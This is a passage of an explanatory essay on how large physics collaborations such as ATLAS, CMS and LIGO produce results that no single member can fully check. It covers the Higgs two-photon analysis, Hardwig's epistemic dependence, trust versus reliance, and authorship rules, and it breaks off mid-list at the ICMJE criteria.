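# Distributed knowledge in big science: results that no single person fully understands

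## How a result with thousands of authors is made

Some physics experiments are so large that a collaboration, a standing organisation of scientists and institutes, has to build them, run them and sign the papers together. The best known are ATLAS, CMS and LIGO. ATLAS and CMS are detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton accelerator at CERN near Geneva. LIGO is a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time from colliding black holes and neutron stars. The results of these experiments rest on the work of hundreds or thousands of specialists. No member could carry out every step, and most members could not check most of the steps. Yet physicists and nearly everyone else treat the results as established. Philosophers and sociologists have long argued about what kind of knowledge this is. The argument now also concerns AI systems,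 which do parts of the work.

ATLAS (2024) had about 6,000 active members in May 2024, including 2,889 scientific authors and about 1,200 doctoral students. CMS (2022) had 6,288 active members in October 2022, including 2,166 physicists with doctorates, 1,102 engineers and 282 technicians. It expected about 2,100 people to sign a typical paper. Gravitational-wave astronomers work in three collaborations, LIGO, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan, which publish joint catalogues such as *GWTC-5.0* (2026). Their combined membership is in the low thousands.

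The most famous author list, with 5,154 names, is on *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015), for which ATLAS and CMS pooled their data. Physics Today reported in *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) that the text takes up 9 of the 33 pages and the names fill the rest. A 2021 paper on vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 has since listed more authors, according to Horizons' *A new world record for participating authors*.

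The discovery of the Higgs boson shows how these people divide the work. The Higgs boson was the last missing particle of the Standard Model, the theory that covers the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. On 4 July 2012, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations announced that they had found a particle that fitted the description. They published the details in *Observation of a New Particle* (2012) and *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). A Higgs boson decays almost at once, and one of its rarer decays produces two photons, particles of light. Neal Hartman, an engineer on ATLAS, wrote in *Who Really Found the Higgs Boson* (Nautilus, 2014) that roughly 100 physicists worked on this one decay and more than 600 on the Higgs analysis as a whole. In particle physics, an analysis is the chain of steps that turns recorded data into one published measurement or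 search result.

The idea behind the two-photon search fits on a line. If two photons come from one parent, their energies E₁ and E₂ and the angle θ between them fix the parent's mass m:

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

Photon pairs from Higgs bosons cluster around one mass and make a bump in the mass distribution, while pairs from other processes can have any mass.

### From collision to photon

ATLAS is a set of nested instruments. Trackers in a magnetic field record the paths of charged particles, calorimeters around them absorb particles and measure their energy, and muon chambers form the outer shell. The two-photon search relies mostly on the electromagnetic calorimeter, where photons and electrons lose their energy in showers of secondary particles. Its first layer is finely segmented because a neutral pion, a very common particle, decays into two photons so close together that a coarser instrument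 would register them as one. Engineers, technicians and physicists built the detector over many years, and they took their targets from theory. According to *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, the designers of CMS used the Higgs boson as a benchmark for what their instrument had to be able to detect.

Bunches of protons cross inside ATLAS about 40 million times a second, far too often to store the data from every crossing. A fast filter, the trigger, keeps a tiny share. Karaca, in *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation*, describes the three levels it had in early running. Electronics first selected events within 2.5 microseconds using coarse data, mainly from the calorimeters, which cut the rate to between 75,000 and 100,000 events a second. Software then reduced it to about 2,000 and finally to about 200. For the two-photon search, the trigger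 required two deposits of energy above thresholds of 20 GeV each in 2011, and of 35 and 25 GeV in 2012. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is a unit of energy and also of mass; a proton weighs a little under one.) Electronics and software specialists run the trigger, but they get the list of what to keep from physicists who have worked out what the Standard Model and its rivals predict. Rejected events are lost permanently, so everyone who later analyses the data is limited by that list.

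The surviving events are patterns of electronic signals, which reconstruction software interprets as particles. It groups neighbouring calorimeter cells into clusters, matches the clusters to tracks, and marks some of them as photon candidates. A jet, the spray of particles from a quark or gluon, can look like a photon, so physicists also require a shower of the right shape with little other energy around it. They then need to know how many real photons fail these requirements, and measuring that is a specialty with its own papers. One method in *Measurement of the photon identification efficiencies with the ATLAS detector* (2016) uses Z bosons, heavy particles that the LHC makes in large numbers, which sometimes decay into two electrons or muons plus a photon. Physicists can identify the photon from the rest of the event, then count how many such photons their criteria would have rejected.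 The software specialists depend in turn on people who know the hardware. Nautilus explains that a changed setting in one subsystem's electronics can hide real signals or produce false ones.

Calibration sets the energy scale. ATLAS physicists first used simulation to correct each photon's energy for losses on the way to the calorimeter and leakage out of the cluster. They then checked the energy scale using Z bosons that decay to an electron and a positron. Earlier experiments had measured the Z mass very precisely, and electrons shower much as photons do, so a Z peak at the wrong mass in some region of the calorimeter means that the energies measured there are off. *Observation of a New Particle* reports that the resulting corrections were about 1%. A 1% error in the energy scale would move a bump at 126 GeV by more than 1 GeV, about three times the systematic uncertainty that ATLAS quoted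 on the mass. Symmetry's *When was the Higgs actually discovered?* reports that Andrew Hard, then a graduate student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had the job of writing the code that selected and calibrated the photons.

### Simulation and background

Before 2012 nobody had seen a Higgs boson in a detector, so only simulation could show what one would look like there. Programs called event generators produce random collisions according to theory. Another program, Geant, then follows each particle through a model of ATLAS and calculates the signals it would leave. Theorists supply the production rates, and *Observation of a New Particle* cites some thirty references for the Higgs rate calculations alone. The two-photon team does not redo these calculations, but it compares the simulation with data where it can. Simulated Z decays, for example, gave a slightly sharper peak than real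 ones, so the physicists blurred the simulated photon energies by 1 to 2% to match.

After all selections, ATLAS had 59,039 candidate photon pairs with masses between 100 and 160 GeV. A Standard Model Higgs boson with a mass of 126.5 GeV would have accounted for about 190 of them. Around three quarters of the sample were genuine photon pairs from ordinary processes, and nearly all the rest contained at least one jet misidentified as a photon.

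To find 190 events among 59,000, the team fitted a smooth curve to the mass spectrum and looked for a bump on top of it. A curve that is too stiff leaves a false bump, while one that is too flexible absorbs a real one. To test the candidate curves, the team fitted each one together with a bump to large simulated samples that contained no Higgs bosons, so any signal the fit found was spurious. The team kept only curves whose spurious signal stayed under 20% of the statistical uncertainty, and from those it chose the most sensitive. It included the remaining bias, at most 6.8 events in any category, in the final fit as an uncertainty. The team did this separately for ten categories of event, because photons in some parts of the detector give a more precise mass than in others. It settled the method before looking at the 2012 data.

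### Five sigma

A systematic uncertainty is a possible error from the instrument, the simulation or the method, which more data alone does not remove. Suppose the background curve predicts 10,000 events in some window. Chance makes such a count scatter by about its square root, here 100 events, which is one standard deviation, or one sigma. An excess of 500 events is therefore a five-sigma excess. Now suppose the curve might also be wrong by 1%, or 100 events. The two uncertainties combine to √(100² + 100²), about 141, so the same excess is only about 3.5 sigma. With a hundred times more data, the excess grows to 50,000 events and the chance scatter to only 1,000, which would give fifty sigma if chance were the only uncertainty. But the 1% uncertainty in the curve is now 10,000 events, so the excess is only about five sigma.

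In the real search, photon reconstruction and identification caused the largest experimental uncertainty on the number of Higgs events, 8% for the 2011 data and 11% for 2012. The width of the expected bump was uncertain by 14%, mainly because of the calorimeter's energy resolution. The analysis team takes most such figures from other groups, which measure them for many analyses at once.

Particle physicists by convention claim a discovery at five sigma. If there were no new particle, chance would produce an excess at least that large about once in 3.5 million tries. *Higgs in a box* (2022) stresses that this figure, called the p-value, is not the probability that the particle does not exist. The two are easy to confuse, and Karaca, who is careful about the trigger, confuses them when defining the p-value.

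*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-sigma rule to the particle searches of the 1960s, when physicists scanned so many plots that some were bound to show a bump by luck. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, adds that many three- and four-sigma effects have vanished with more data, and that systematic uncertainties are hard to estimate. If they dominate and someone has underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and the p-value is some 20,000 times larger. Part of the five-sigma margin therefore guards against mistakes in numbers that the people doing the final test took from someone else. Lyons would prefer a sliding scale, with three sigma for an effect everyone expects and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos.

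For the test itself the physicists write down a likelihood, the probability of the observed data given a signal strength μ and a long list of further parameters that stand for the systematic uncertainties. μ = 0 means background only, and μ = 1 means a Higgs boson at exactly the predicted rate. They then compute

λ(μ) = (best likelihood with μ fixed) / (best likelihood with μ free).

If λ(0) is close to 1, background alone fits the data about as well as anything can. The closer λ(0) is to 0, the worse background alone fits the data, and the smaller the p-value.

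The hundred or so physicists on ATLAS's two-photon channel found a signal of 4.5 sigma at 126.5 GeV, short of the 5 sigma the field requires for a discovery. They had also been somewhat lucky, since a Standard Model Higgs boson should have given them about 2.5. Another group combined their result with searches for other decays, chiefly to four electrons or muons (3.6 sigma) and to two W bosons (2.8). The group could not simply add the results together, because the channels share uncertainties. For example, five parameters for the energy scale of electrons and photons enter both the two-photon and the four-lepton searches, and the combination has to vary them together. *Observation of a New Particle* reported a combined significance of 5.9 sigma, or 5.1 after a correction for the chance of a bump turning up anywhere between 110 and 600 GeV.

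In *Collaborative Networks in Particle Physics*, Raynaud counted 2,932 authors on the ATLAS paper and 2,898 on its CMS counterpart. The ATLAS names fill 13 of the paper's 29 pages, and the list doesn't show who did what. The collaboration dedicated the paper to colleagues who died before seeing the result.

### Four ways to grasp the whole

Did anyone understand this result? That depends on what understanding it would take. It could mean any of four abilities:

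- Doing: being able to carry out every part oneself.
- Checking: being able to tell, for every part, whether somebody else did it properly.
- Outlining: being able to explain what every part does and why the result needs it.
- Knowing whom to ask: being able to name, for every part, a person or group who can answer for it.

Nobody can do every part of the work. That person would have to design radiation-hard electronics, calculate Higgs production rates, write trigger software and fit mass spectra, all at the standard of people who have spent careers on one of these. The collaborations do not expect even whole institutes to do everything. CMS has a class of associated institute for groups that bring engineering or computing skills, and does not expect their members to take part in physics analysis.

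Checking a part of the work can be easier than doing it: a physicist who could not calibrate a calorimeter can still see that the Z peak is in the wrong place. A good physicist could probably learn to check any one part in a year or two, but there are far too many parts for one person to learn to check them all in a working life. In practice people check work close to their own. In the last week before the announcement, Hard told Symmetry, the group held a meeting of more than ten hours, and a colleague accused Hard of having a bug in the photon code. Unlike most of the 2,932 authors, that colleague was close enough to the work to make the accusation.

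Other tests check many parts at once without inspecting any of them directly. A Z peak at the right mass is evidence that the calorimeter, the reconstruction and the calibration are all working, and someone who couldn't inspect any of the three can still understand it. Such a test gives good reason to believe that a part works, but it will miss a fault that affects photons but not electrons.

A single person can outline the whole chain behind the result. The discovery paper does this in about 16 pages, and its references are a partial guide to whom to ask.

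The spokesperson, the elected head of a collaboration, plausibly has the last two of these abilities but not the first two. ATLAS's *The Collaboration* describes the spokesperson as having overall responsibility for day-to-day organisation, with separate coordinators for technical matters, resources and upgrades, which suggests that the job consists largely of knowing whom to ask. The spokesperson also needs a good grasp of the outline. Joe Incandela, the CMS spokesperson in 2012, told Symmetry that the first bump in December 2011 was far from convincing, because the channel was so delicate that a tiny mistake or an unlucky spread of background events could have produced it. Incandela was convinced by a bump that appeared months later at the same mass in two independent channels. Seeing why that was stronger evidence takes a firm understanding of how the parts fit together, but not the ability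 to audit the photon code.

A convener, a physicist who coordinates one working group, can usually do several of the steps within the group's own subject and check most of the others. Outside that subject, a convener can probably only outline the steps, like the spokesperson, and perhaps has fewer people to call. Marumi Kado, a convener of the ATLAS group that combined the channels, told Nautilus that the final analysis "was actually quite simple" and that most of the success came from how others had designed, built and calibrated the detector over 25 years.

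Nobody has tested spokespersons and conveners on all this, so it is a judgement based on what the jobs involve and what a few people who have held them have said. If it is right, the people with the widest view of the Higgs discovery had to take most of its parts on someone else's word. They knew whom to ask, but they still needed some reason to believe the answers.

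## Knowing something because others know it

A physicist in the two-photon group believes that the photon energies are right because the calibration specialists vouch for them. This reason for the belief is about the specialists, not the photons. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on another person's work or word for something one has not established oneself. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked whether a belief held this way can be rational, and whether it can be knowledge.

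Hardwig starts with two people, A and B, and a proposition p. A has evidence for p, meaning arguments or facts that count towards its truth. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Perhaps B knows that A has spent years on the question. Hardwig claims that B then has good reasons to believe p too.

These reasons are not evidence for p, however. The case for p is as strong after B hears about A's work as it was before. If B vouches for A, and C vouches for B, the chain must still end with someone who has investigated p itself.

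B can rationally rely on A even in the case Hardwig imagines, where B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, could not judge whether A did it well, and perhaps could not even follow A's explanation. Hardwig, who struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, believes in relativity this way. If such beliefs were irrational, it would follow, strangely, that people become less rational as their society learns more, because nobody can check more than a small fraction of what a modern society knows.

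B cannot assess A's work, so to check up on A, B has to ask another expert, C, and then depends on C as well. Hardwig concludes that a layperson should usually defer to the expert rather than read up a little and decide alone. The exceptions are when the layperson has grounds to think the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. Fellow experts can worry less about such motives because they can test the argument.

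### Ninety-nine authors and 47 events

Hardwig argues that experts are laypeople about most of what they use in their own work. His main example is a 1983 paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) in California. They were looking for short-lived particles that contain a charm quark, so they sent a beam of high-energy photons into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and photographed the trails.

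William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig how much work this had taken. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups divided more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 charm events, of which 37 survived the final cuts. The West Coast group, with 40 physicists and technicians and about a third of the data, spent around 60 person-years analyzing its share. If the other groups worked at the same pace, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, or six for every charm event. One person would have needed about 280 years to do this work, and Bugg expected another group to have a better measurement within three years.

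Many of the article's 99 authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. A few people who knew the data best wrote the draft, and the others then corrected it and argued over the methods. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

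Hardwig reduces this kind of work to a chain of five people. The table illustrates the chain with a simplified version of the Higgs search.

| Person | Works out | Takes from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | m: the photon energies are right | – |
| B | n: the background curve creates no false bump | – |
| C | if m, then o: there is an excess of photon pairs near 126.5 GeV | m, from A |
| D | if n and o, then p: there is a new particle | n, from B; o, from C |
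| E | – | p, from D |

D comes closest to knowing p, but has no evidence of D's own for n or o. Hardwig finds it unattractive to say that nobody knows p, because then most of science would not be knowledge. Perhaps D and E know p vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or perhaps only the five together know it, so that D may say "we know" but not "I know". Others have since built this second idea into theories of group knowledge. Hardwig suspects that people will find community knowledge easier to accept, since it preserves the old rule that a knower must have the evidence and understand it, but leaves the decision to the reader. If vicarious knowledge is possible, the spokesperson of ATLAS can know, largely by knowing whom to ask, that the Higgs boson exists.

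### The evidence people do have

Several philosophers, including Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman, think Hardwig gives up too soon on explaining knowledge by the individual's own evidence. Miller and Freiman summarise the objection in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. E has no evidence about photons, but may have plenty about D, such as D's record of correct predictions, D's apparent sincerity, and agreement from other sources. If this indirect evidence is good enough, E knows p in the ordinary way, without any need for vicarious or communal knowledge.

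Boaz Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, defends Hardwig with a story about two newspaper readers. In November 1919 Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity. According to John Earman and Clark Glymour, Eddington had discarded eighteen photographic plates without a scientific reason, and including them would have made the results favour Newton. Daniel Kennefick disputes this, but the story assumes it is true. The next day a reader called Hyde sees the headline and comes to believe the theory. In a world that differs only in that Eddington's team did the work properly, a reader called Jekyll sees the same headline and comes to believe it too. Miller argues that Jekyll knows the theory is true and Hyde does not. Since both have a true belief and the same evidence for it, the difference must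 lie in what Eddington's team had.

A critic can deny that Jekyll knows anything, since Jekyll would have believed the headline even if the work behind it had been bad. Miller replies that many ordinary beliefs are like Jekyll's, so the critic would have to give up much of what people think they know. In an anonymous survey of about 3,200 scientists, only 0.3% admitted to falsifying data, but 15.5% admitted to dropping observations because of a gut feeling that they were inaccurate. Scientists with a good reputation may be more tempted to cut corners, because colleagues are less likely to check their work.

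Later confirmation does not always help Hyde or Jekyll either, because it adds support only if it is independent. Scientists may do an expensive experiment only once, and every later report then goes back to the same source. Miller compares this to Wittgenstein's example of someone who checks a newspaper story by buying more copies of the same newspaper.

Miller's argument does not quite prove that a community holds the knowledge. Two people might read the same temperature from two thermometers, one working and one broken but right by luck. Only the person with the working thermometer knows the temperature, yet nobody concludes that the thermometer shares in the knowledge. Miller would answer that Hyde's case involves no luck, because scientists who cut corners have a fair idea of what the answer should be and so often report true things. Whoever is right about the word "knowledge", evidence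 about specialists' general standing does not settle whether they did this particular piece of work properly.

### Trust and reliance

In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that A's character fills the gap. As Kristina Rolin explains in *Trust in Science* (2020), B's belief is only as reliable as A is. A has to be honest, competent, conscientious and good at judging the limits of their own competence. The last condition matters because an honest expert who unknowingly strays outside their subject can mislead B as badly as a liar can.

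Hardwig considered a less demanding answer, that scientists behave well because cheating is against their interests. Hardwig thought better institutions would help, but that none is "people-proof". Rolin reports further doubts from the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold. Peer reviewers do not audit every stage of research, and the people who discover misconduct often cannot punish it. Heavier monitoring can also backfire, because some scientists take it as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to deserve trust.

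A physicist who counts on a colleague's honesty has a different attitude from one who counts on the colleague's fear of getting caught. Following Annette Baier, many philosophers call the first attitude trust and the second reliance. Trust assumes goodwill, and we can trust only someone who can be held responsible and who can betray us. Reliance requires only the expectation that a person or thing will perform. A physicist is disappointed when a calorimeter fails, but betrayed when a colleague invents the calibration figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that trust always involves risk, because nobody would need it if the outcome were guaranteed.

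Many philosophers hold that modern collaborative science needs trust, not just reliance. For this reason, Koskinen sees a problem in scientists' growing dependence on AI in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*.

### What colleagues can check

Colleagues in a research group are usually less helpless than Hardwig's layperson. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, therefore distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Scientists depend opaquely on a colleague if they lack the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work or to assess it in depth. If they have the expertise but leave the work to the colleague, perhaps to save time, their dependence is translucent. Many cases fall in between. A physicist searching for Higgs decays to four leptons could probably follow how the photon specialists set the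 electron energy scale that both groups use, but probably depends opaquely on whoever designed the radiation-hard electronics.

Jebeile (2018), in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, points out that scientists give their colleagues photographs, samples, diagrams and data files as well as testimony. A scientist with the right training can judge this material directly, without asking whether the colleague believes in it, but still has to assume that the colleague produced it properly.

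Wagenknecht observed and interviewed scientists at work, including members of a molecular biology laboratory and a planetary science group. Hardwig had considered trust between scientists to be at least partly blind, but the scientists Wagenknecht studied wanted some experience of a colleague before trusting them, and their trust grew slowly. According to Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, the scientists questioned one another, sometimes watched one another work, compared colleagues' claims with what they already knew, and asked for second opinions. Trust was rarely their only reason for believing a result, but it still mattered because nobody else knew the details as well as the person running the experiment.

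Rolin thinks this holds more for competence than for honesty. Scientists look for evidence that a collaborator is competent, but they presume honesty until they have cause for doubt. Rolin thinks they are right to do so, because doubting a group member's honesty without a reason is morally wrong.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to ATLAS. A member can watch a few colleagues at work, but not thousands. Questioning colleagues also works less well as dependence becomes more opaque, because a listener who does not know the subject can tell whether an answer is fluent but not whether it is right.

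### Which errors to accept

An honest and competent colleague may still accept a kind of error that others would not. *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* (Wilholt, 2015) uses a medical example to show why no method is simply the most reliable. Suppose that 40,000 of Germany's 80 million people have HIV, and that a rapid test detects all of them but also gives a false positive for 0.3% of the others. If everyone takes the test, it produces 239,880 false positives and is right 99.70% of the time. A fake test that always comes out negative is useless, but it would be right 99.95% of the time.

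Scientists have to balance the risk of false positives, the risk of false negatives, and what Wilholt calls power, the rate at which a method gives definite results for the effort spent. A very cautious method produces few errors of either kind but often leaves the question open. Choosing a balance means judging how bad each outcome would be, and the aim of finding the truth does not settle that on its own. If each scientist chose individually, colleagues would have to guess that scientist's values before using the results. Research communities avoid this by adopting common standards, which are partly conventions.

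Five sigma is a convention of this kind. It protects physicists from false discoveries but makes them wait longer to claim real ones. The two-photon team's limit on spurious signal, 20% of the statistical uncertainty, also looks like a choice about how much error to accept. Anyone who uses the result adopts that choice, usually without having thought about it. Wilholt therefore argues that people who trust a result trust the community that set the standards as well as the scientists who applied them. They also trust the way the group is organised, because a group of trustworthy people can still be untrustworthy if information does not reach the members who need it.

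### A hundred steps

How reliable do the individual steps have to be? Suppose that a result depends on 100 steps, each right with probability 0.999, and that the steps are independent. The probability that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

so roughly one such result in ten contains a mistake. Now suppose that checks catch nine errors in ten, and that the group corrects what they catch. The chance of an error surviving in any one step falls to 0.0001, and the probability that all the steps are right rises to

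0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990

The checks help as much as cutting every specialist's error rate by a factor of ten. If each step were right with probability only 0.99, the probability that the whole result is right would be about 0.366 without checks and 0.905 with them.

Without checks, links between errors can make the result much more reliable but hardly any less. The probability that everything is right would be 0.900 if no two errors ever occurred together, and 0.999 if they always did. The danger is that checks will miss errors, because people who check a step often use the same simulation, or learned the same habits, as the people who did it. Suppose that half of all errors come from something the checkers share with the people they check, and that checks catch none of these but still catch nine in ten of the others. Then 55% of errors survive instead of 10%, and the probability that all 100 steps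 are right is only about 0.946. The chance of a mistake in the result is more than five times what the simple calculation gave.

The assumption also hides the risk of many results sharing a step. Many ATLAS analyses use the same photon energy scale, so an error in it could affect them all, and they might agree with one another and still all be wrong.

In Jebeile's case study, the Herschel space telescope, data went through a series of centres, each processing the previous one's output, and then to astronomers who processed them again. A scientist who cannot assess the incoming data will pass on any error in them. Checks may therefore be weakest where dependence is opaque, whereas the calculation assumes that they catch nine errors in ten everywhere. On the other hand, the calculation treats every mistake as fatal, while many real ones are small enough to fall within the systematic uncertainty.

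### Does science need trust at all?

Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, argue that people can learn from scientific experts without trusting them. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, makes a similar case about scientists and their colleagues. Machery accepts that scientists usually trust their collaborators, but denies that they have to.

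Machery's definitions of trust and reliance leave out Baier's condition of goodwill. To trust colleagues' reports is to assume that they have good reasons for them. To rely on colleagues is to assume only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies on batters in this sense. Tony Gwynn has the best single-season batting average since 1941, .394, and still failed more often than not. Any sensible manager would put him in the line-up without assuming that he was about to get a hit. Scientists could likewise act on one another's reports while suspending judgement about whether they are right. They would choose whom to rely on by looking for real signs of competence and effort, and they would keep asking to see the data.

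Machery's motive is partly practical. A senior scientist, Rosalind Coleman, stopped reviewing a postdoc's original data after exciting early results, and later learned that the postdoc had been making data up. If science required trust, Coleman would have had to give up research or go on trusting without justification. Relying on people while checking their work avoids both. Investigators of scientific fraud have found that the culprits' collaborators rarely checked the data they received.

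The advice to check is good, but baseball is a poor model for a long chain of work, because a single bad step can ruin an analysis, whereas a team can win even when most of its batters fail. If D assumes only that n and o might be true, D can conclude only that p might be true, and ATLAS announced much more than that. Machery could reply that physicists don't have to assume a step is right, because they can estimate how wrong it might be, as they do when they calculate a systematic uncertainty. But in a large collaboration, that estimate usually comes from a colleague too.

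Checking has the same limit. Where dependence is opaque, someone else has to do the checking, and the physicist has to take that person's word, as Hardwig's B had to take C's. A physicist can verify any one colleague's work instead of trusting it, but nobody can do this for all of them at once. To judge the rest, even Machery's physicist needs reliable signs of who is competent and who is trying, and in a collaboration of several thousand people, few members can gather those signs first-hand.

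## Membership, authorship and reputation as grounds of trust

A large collaboration controls some of these signs centrally by deciding who can join, what newcomers must do before they sign papers, and who gets posts and conference talks. A member who has never met the calibration specialists at least knows that they went through this process.

### Qualifying as an author

In most sciences, people become authors of a paper by working on it, but members of the big physics collaborations qualify once and then sign nearly everything their collaboration publishes while they belong to it.

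Newcomers to ATLAS qualify for authorship through technical or service work, not by analysing physics data. The leader of the newcomer's local team is responsible for choosing the task and getting it approved through a technical supervisor (ATLAS, 2017). The suggestions in Argonne National Laboratory's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* include software for validating jets, signal processing for a calorimeter, and design files for a new inner tracker.

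CMS's *Authorship* requires prospective authors to spend at least a year in the collaboration as a doctoral student or scientist and to complete six months of service duties, or four if they registered after 1 July 2025. For physicists and engineers, a share of the detector's maintenance and operation costs must also be paid. ALICE (2019), the LHC experiment that specialises in collisions of heavy nuclei, has similar rules. Physicists, postdocs and senior engineers wait a year, and doctoral students wait six months. The students must also do six months of service work, and can lose the right to sign papers if they don't finish it in time.

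The LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2023) grants authorship to members who give LIGO at least half of their research effort for at least a year, averaging at least seven hours a week. Engineers and technicians who did important work on the detectors also qualify. The collaboration's earlier rules (LIGO Scientific Collaboration, 2018) did not include the seven-hour minimum. Freise, Tanner and colleagues (2026) have since issued a new edition of the rules, *Policies and Procedures of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration*, so details may have changed.

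Under a first draft of plans for IGWN, a joint organisation for gravitational-wave astronomy, members would become authors automatically through work on operations and infrastructure, because such work "contributes to the success of the organization and not individuals". Someone who had worked only on a particular paper would have to ask to sign it and get an executive committee's approval.

Hardwig wanted experts to be honest, competent, conscientious and aware of their own limits, and colleagues can learn only some of this from the fact that someone has qualified. A supervisor who watches a newcomer spend months on a dull technical job learns something about how conscientious the newcomer is, and also how competent, but only at that job. A person who makes excellent design files for a tracker may know little about fitting a mass spectrum. The payments keep the detector running but have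 no bearing on whether anyone's work is reliable.

### Leaving, and taking one's name off

People who leave ATLAS stay on the author list for a year, according to ATLAS (2020). ALICE allows twelve months, or six for doctoral students. LIGO issues a new list every February and August, so former members remain for 12 to 18 months, while new members wait 8 to 14 months to appear. Each LIGO paper uses the list current when its first draft circulates.

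Members can therefore sign a paper they did no work on, or be left off one after doing much of the work. Being left off is a real risk for young scientists, since ATLAS concedes that getting an analysis approved and published can take longer than a student or postdoc stays. LIGO can add members who contributed significantly to a paper but are not on the author list.

Authors can also withdraw. LIGO members may ask to have their names left off a particular paper, and the collaboration does not take this as disagreement unless they say so. Their last chance to ask is during the final week in which the draft circulates. ALICE authors can also withdraw from a particular paper, but a team leader needs a qualified author's consent to remove them. CMS team leaders have more power and can mark a newly qualified member as a non-author or later remove the member's right to sign.

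A missing name may therefore mean that the person disagreed with the result, left too early, joined too late or lost the team leader's support. An outsider can't tell which, and probably won't notice one missing name among thousands.

### Reading an alphabetical list

The author list on *GWTC-5.0* begins with A. G. Abac of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Potsdam. The list is alphabetical, whereas in many fields the first author is the person who did most of the work. A reader can conclude that the people listed qualified for authorship and had not left the collaboration long before, but not who did the analysis, wrote the text or checked it.

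A reader also cannot assume that every listed author has read the paper. Habgood-Coote says in *What's the Point of Authors?* that many of a CERN paper's authors will not have read it, and so cannot reasonably be taken to believe its main claim. That conclusion goes too far, because authors who haven't read the paper could still believe the claim on the word of colleagues who know more, as Hardwig's E believes p.

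ATLAS defends its author list on the grounds that every result depends on a chain of work, from building and calibrating the detector to writing the article. It regards all members as equal shareholders in the data. In 2019 it asked a group of members whether small teams should be able to publish technical papers under their own names, using the collaboration's internal simulations. The group advised against it, fearing that people would neglect slow calibration work for quick projects that made good papers, and that they would quarrel over whose names to include.

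If that fear is justified, the long list indirectly makes results more reliable by keeping good people in jobs that outsiders don't notice. LIGO accepts the risk in some cases by letting teams petition for a short author list on papers about calibration or data quality, provided they report no new observations. It may also list the main authors first and everyone else after them alphabetically.

Habgood-Coote lists several ways readers might judge a paper with many authors: by the lead author, the average credibility of all the authors, the most or least credible author, or the reputation of the journal or laboratory. An ATLAS paper has no lead author, and hardly anyone could rate 2,900 people, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the reputation of ATLAS itself.

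### Where individual reputation is kept

Members can find out much more about one another. Each ATLAS publication has internal notes that name the people on the analysis team and describe what they did. ALICE requires an analysis note for every physics result, signed by essentially everyone who contributed to it, and the working group's conveners decide who counts as a contributor. Both collaborations therefore gather information about who worked on a particular paper, though Habgood-Coote writes that CERN does not. ATLAS also has a database, open to all members, of the posts people have held and their contributions.

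The post a member holds is another sign of reputation. To choose the convener of a physics group, ATLAS asks the whole collaboration for nominations and appoints a search committee. Members in distant parts of the experiment can take the appointment as evidence that people closer to the work think well of the convener. The evidence is weaker for junior posts, because a few individuals often choose who fills them. In a survey by the collaboration's early-career board, members were reasonably satisfied with the transparency of elections, but not always with that of these junior appointments.

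Conference talks are harder to interpret. ATLAS ranks possible speakers by their contributions, by nominations from project and institute leaders, and by how long ago they last gave a talk. Speakers must also have done a minimum of technical work over the previous three years. But collaborations also use talks to help people's careers. According to Habgood-Coote, Karin Knorr Cetina, a sociologist who did fieldwork among particle physicists, found that many different people might present the same research, depending on who needed the exposure. ALICE openly gives priority to young scientists without a stable job, and LIGO to members at critical points in their careers. This may be fair to the speakers, but it means the speaker is not necessarily the person who knows the work best.

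Some good work leaves little trace. If two teams develop rival designs for a component and ATLAS picks one, the other team has no finished product to show. Its members may have been just as careful, and may know better than anyone why the rejected design would have failed.

Very little of this information leaves the collaboration, and it does so mainly through reference letters, whose writers can draw on the internal notes and the database. ATLAS admits that outsiders struggle to understand what a convener does, and that employers outside universities may not ask for letters. It still opposes publishing the internal notes, for much the same reason that it opposes short author lists. Analyses are easy to document and count, so their authors would get most of the recognition, and the collaboration might lose experts in hardware, software and operations.

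Members can therefore rely on individual reputation, while outsiders have to trust that ATLAS gave each job to someone fit to do it. The arrangement has one advantage for outsiders, which is that holding a whole group responsible for its mistakes gives the group a reason to build its own quality control. Habgood-Coote makes this point, citing Peter Galison's essay "The Collective Author".

### The medical standard

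Medical journals start from the individual. Under the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in the 2018 wording that Habgood-Coote gives, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

- make a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
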